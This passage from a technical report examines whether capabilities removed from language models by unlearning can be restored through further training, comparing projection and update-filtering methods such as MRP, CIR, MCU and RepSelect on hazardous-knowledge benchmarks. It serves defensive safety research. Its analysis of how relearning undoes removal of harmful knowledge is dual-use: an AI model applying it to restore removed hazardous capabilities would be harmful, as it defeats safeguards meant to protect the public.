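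## Whether the removed capability can be relearned

The derivation assumed that nobody retrains the readout after the edit. But developers often tune an edited model to repair damage, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. This training can restore a removed capability, which researchers call relearning.

### Refitting the readout

As noted for concept erasure, a classifier can undo soft shrinkage by dividing each component by its retained fraction g_j. A readout refitted by least squares does the same by replacing each weight w_j with w_j/g_j. A refit can undo any edit matrix M that has an inverse, such as a negated conceptor, because applying the readout wᵀM⁻¹ to Mx gives wᵀx. Soft shrinkage therefore deletes nothing by itself, and after a refit it is equivalent to no edit. The work on concept erasure showed that projections that delete the same directions become equivalent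 to each other after a refit.

Undoing a strong shrinkage takes large weights, which a ridge penalty discourages. Let λ_j be the component's variance before the edit and τ the penalty on the new weight v. The refit then minimises λ_j(w_j − vg_j)² + τv², and the solution restores this share of the original coefficient:

recovered fraction = λ_jg_j²/(λ_jg_j² + τ)

This calculation, which is original to this report, applies the usual ridge regression formula to the variance that remains after the edit. The table gives the result for λ_j = 1 and τ = 0.01.

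| Fraction kept by the edit, g_j | Fraction recovered by the refit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 |

Scaling a direction down to a tenth leaves 1% of the harmful energy along it. The refit brings the coefficient back to half its original value, which brings the energy back to 25%. Scaling down to a fiftieth works almost as well as deletion here, but only because of the penalty in the refit, and the developer doesn't control the penalty that someone else uses.

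Refitting repairs retained tasks in the same way. With g_j = 0.1, a retained task loses 81% of its energy along the direction when its readout is frozen, but only 25% after the refit. Side effects can therefore look much smaller if researchers tune the model before testing it, as they do for GLUE. But if the retained and harmful tasks use the same later weights, training on harmless data may also scale the direction up again and restore the harmful capability.

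*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, provides a little evidence on shrinkage. Among the methods it lists as failing to withstand further training, one allowed only changes that shrank weights and another allowed only changes that shrank activations. This supports the formula only weakly, because the report gives no figures for either method and neither shrank chosen directions.

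### Deleting a direction at one layer

A hard projection sets g_j to zero, so no refit can recover anything from the deleted direction. But other directions may carry some of the same information. If another component has correlation r with the deleted one, a refitted readout can use it to recover a fraction r² of the deleted component's variance, or 81% when r is 0.9.

Layers after the projection can also restore the deleted information if they can compute it from what remains, because in most language models each layer adds its output to a running total.

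Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, nevertheless argue that projection makes unlearning irreversible. Their method, MRP, inserts the matrix

P = I − QᵀQ

after a few chosen layers. The rows of Q are the directions to delete. To find them, MRP takes the representations of the forget examples, removes everything that lies in the span of 200 retained examples, and keeps the two leading principal components of the rest. Training then adjusts Q to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.

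The argument for irreversibility is that Px contains no trace of the deleted component, and a second projection can't restore it. This is true of P, but the argument doesn't cover information held in other directions or rebuilt by later layers. It also requires the rows of Q to be perpendicular and of length one. The published algorithm enforces this before training adjusts Q, but not afterwards. If a row's length became 0.95, the edit would keep about 10% of that direction, and a refit could undo it.

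To test relearning, Wu and colleagues removed one school biology topic, how genes produce traits, from LLaMA2-7B and then trained the model on neighbouring topics for five epochs. After this training, accuracy on the removed topic was 38.3% when MRP had been used to remove it and about 50% when the other methods had. Guessing gives about 35%. Accuracy on the retained subjects also rose during the training. Wu and colleagues attribute this rise to useful transfer between subjects, but it would also happen if the training repaired side effects.

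This was a mild test, with a narrow topic and brief training on related material. The WMDP experiments tested whether removing one subject after another brings the earlier ones back, rather than whether a removed subject can be relearned. Other methods do have this problem. Gradient ascent, for example, lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on school biology from 64.0% to 36.3%, but accuracy rose to 44.7% as the model then unlearned chemistry and physics. MRP largely avoided this, but its protection depends on the inserted matrices staying in place, which a developer who publishes the weights can't guarantee.

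### Keeping common features out of the update

Other methods are meant to make changes where further training is unlikely to reverse them. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) started from the side effect that unlearning one fact can have on another. They compared the weight update that would make a small model forget that the capital of France is Paris with the update for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid. The two updates pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, so much of each must act on features that the two sentences share, such as the idea of a capital.

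Sondej and Yang think that this also explains relearning. If unlearning works by damaging common features, any text that uses those features can help to repair them. Their method, CIR, removes the common features from each update. A training step changes the weights of a feed-forward layer by the product of two vectors, the activation entering the layer and the gradient arriving at its output. CIR changes the step as follows:

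1. Record both kinds of vector across the forget set and compute their means and principal components.
2. For each forget example, project the leading components out of both vectors, starting with the mean. Sondej and Yang remove 24 from the activations and 36 from the gradients.
3. Multiply what remains of the two vectors and apply the result to the weights.
4. Recompute the components after each pass through the forget set.

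The hard projection here applies only to the update, so the model's activations keep all their directions. Suppose a forget example has the activation (10, 1, 0) and a harmless one has (10, 0, 1), where the first coordinate represents a feature common to all biology text. An ordinary update changes the layer's output for each input in proportion to that input's inner product with the forget example. These products are 101 for the forget example and 100 for the harmless one, so the harmless output changes 99% as much. Projecting the first coordinate out of the update reduces the products to 1 and 0, so the harmless output doesn't change.

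CIR uses the forget set's leading components as a proxy for the directions that retained tasks use, whereas null-space projection measures those directions on retain data. The proxy is reasonable for rare facts, but Sondej and Yang expect it to work less well for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose features may be common in ordinary text.

They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B and stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. After relearning, the remaining drop in WMDP accuracy was more than 30 times as large as with the best earlier method, which they had allowed a 3% rise in loss. The ratio can be this high only because the earlier method's lasting drop was at most about one percentage point.

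Sondej and Yang also examined 50 unlearning runs and found that relearning could usually reverse the forgetting that occurred after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but not the forgetting before that point. This suggests that side effects and relearning have a common cause. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and the forgetting that came with larger side effects also came later in each run, so something else about the later updates may explain the pattern.

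### Leading and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, along each principal component. Unlearning changed the activations most along the leading components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components.

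They explain this with a linear approximation of training, in which the share of the change reversed along component k after T steps is

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the component's variance and c is a constant. By the time training has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it has reversed only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The refitting formula behaves similarly. With g_j = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the refit recovers 91% of the coefficient when the variance is 10 and 1% when it is 0.01.

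The exponential formula predicts full recovery along every component given enough training steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore also argue that minor components mostly record details of individual examples, so the gradients from different examples tend to cancel and training never restores the old values. This holds strictly only if related examples share no signal along the component, because even a weak shared signal could accumulate.

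Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the leading components from a representation h before computing the forget loss:

P⊥h = h − Σ⟨h, v_k⟩v_k, summed over k = 0 to K − 1

Here v₀ is the direction of the mean, and v₁ to v_(K−1) are the leading principal components. Changes along these directions don't affect the loss, so training mostly alters the minor components. K was 8 for biology and 32 for cybersecurity, out of 4,096 dimensions.

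MCU can be combined with other methods. The table shows results for MCU combined with MLP Breaking, both with and without CIR. MLP Breaking is a loss from Sondej and Yang that pushes each feed-forward layer's output away from its original direction. The WMDP columns give the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to the right answer. To test relearning, Xiao and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. The MMLU scores come from the cybersecurity runs.

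| Method | MMLU | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| With MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR, which nearly eliminated the loss on MMLU and made relearning much less effective. MCU did little by itself, but adding it to CIR lowered scores after relearning by another three to six points. MCU still helped when Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well before relearning. In that comparison, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it.

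The best evidence that the leading components matter comes from a control experiment in which Xiao and colleagues removed either 32 lower-ranked directions or 32 random ones instead of the 32 leading directions. After relearning, the cybersecurity scores were 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, about the same as with CIR alone.

Other results are less clear. Leaving the mean direction out of the projection raised the relearned biology score to 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU. Combining CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions that are robust to small weight changes, gave 28.5% on cybersecurity and 31.4% on biology. This combination did better than MCU on one subject and worse on the other, without singling out minor components.

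### A soft version of the filter

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, replaced CIR's hard projection with soft shrinkage. RepSelect adds up the weight gradient over the whole forget set and splits it into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength s_i. It takes the 512 strongest pairs and multiplies the gradient, on both the input side and the output side, by

(weakest of the 512 strengths)/s_i

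If three pairs had strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the factors would be 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Applying them on both sides would change the strengths to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the strongest pair would become the weakest. RepSelect then changes the weights in a single step.

Sondej and colleagues held one measure of side effects fixed by giving every method the same small limit on how much its predictions for Wikipedia text could change. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of each token in the correct biology answers was 16.0% before unlearning. RepSelect lowered it to 2.0%, and relearning raised it only to 3.8%. The best earlier method, a gentler form of gradient ascent, lowered it to 13.7%, and relearning raised it to 14.8%. Five other recovery tests on the RepSelect model gave probabilities between 1.9% and 2.7%. The RepSelect model's MMLU accuracy fell from 64.0% to 63.8%.

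Across three models and five benchmarks, the reduction that remained after relearning was 4 to 40 times that of the best earlier method, but it was sometimes small in absolute terms. The probability of harmful replies about animal abuse after relearning was only about 13% lower than in a model that had never gone through unlearning. This fits Sondej and Yang's warning about tendencies.

Stronger removal had large side effects. When Sondej and colleagues loosened the limit a hundredfold, the biology probability after relearning fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 49.4%, compared with 71.3% for the unedited model in the same test. The derivation also predicts that side effects grow quickly near complete removal. However, this result conflicts with the claim that disruptive unlearning doesn't last, because the model relearned less when the unlearning was more disruptive.

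Avoiding the leading components helps, which is surprising at first because they would be the better choice if the edit deleted directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the forget set's ten leading components carry 19.3% of the forget set's variance and 4.5% of the retain set's, while the hundred or so components around rank 350 carry 5.0% and 3.6%. Deleting the leading components would therefore remove more forget-set variance for each unit of retain-set variance lost.

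A weight update works differently from a deletion. A small change of size δ along a direction raises the forget loss roughly in proportion to δ, but damages retained tasks roughly in proportion to δ² times the retained variance. The best δ is therefore proportional to the forget gradient along that direction divided by the retained variance. As a result, many small changes in rarely used directions can cause more forgetting with the same damage than one large change in a commonly used direction.

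Sondej and colleagues derive a matrix version of this rule, which multiplies the forget gradient on each side by the inverse of a retained covariance matrix. The rule needs retain data, while standard RepSelect uses only the forget set. In a version with stronger shrinkage, measuring the components on retain data instead of the forget set lowered the relearned score for facts about famous people from 37.5% to 23.8% on Qwen3.5-9B. On WMDP, the choice changed the score by less than a point. As in the derivation, an edit can do better if it accounts for what the retained tasks use.

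These experiments compare weaker with stronger shrinkage of the update, so the refitting formula's main prediction about hard and soft removal remains untested. Testing it would require deleting a set of directions in one model, scaling down the same directions in another, and then retraining both.

### The parallel with principal component regression

PCR also relies on the assumption that dropping minor components does little harm, because the inputs hardly vary along them and noisy data make their coefficients hard to estimate. Each reason has a counterpart in unlearning.

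If retained text hardly varies along a component, interfering with the harmful capability along that component has limited side effects.

Estimation noise makes a removed capability harder to relearn, because whoever retrains the model has to estimate the removed coefficient from examples. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the typical error is 0.1 along a component with variance 1, but it is 1 along a component with variance 0.01. A true coefficient of 0.5 would be easy to recover in the first case and hard to distinguish from noise in the second.

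This protection weakens as more data reduces the noise, and any part of the capability that depends on the leading components may survive the edit. The old objection to PCR, that a low-variance component can be essential to some task, also applies. Sondej and colleagues found that the minor components respond to narrow technical details. Legitimate specialists also need such details, and MMLU and the loss on Wikipedia text would reveal little if the model lost them.
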